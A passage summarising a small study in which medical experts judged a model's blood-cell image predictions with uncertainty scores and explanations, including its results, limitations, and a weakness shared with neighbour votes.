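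The researchers asked five medical experts about nine images of blood cells. The experts first saw the image, the prediction and the uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed. They then saw which parts of the image contributed to the uncertainty and said whether their confidence had changed.

Even when they could see the score, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The explanations tended to raise their confidence when the prediction was correct and lower it when the prediction was wrong and the score was high. When the prediction was wrong and the score was low, the effect was mixed. In four responses, the expert reported more confidence because the highlighted areas matched their own doubts about the image.

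With five experts and three images of each type, these results are only suggestive. No group answered twice without an explanation, so some of the changes could have come from taking a second look. The study by Wang and colleagues does identify a problem that uncertainty scores share with neighbour votes. Users get no warning when a wrong prediction has a low uncertainty score, or when its neighbours all have the predicted label.
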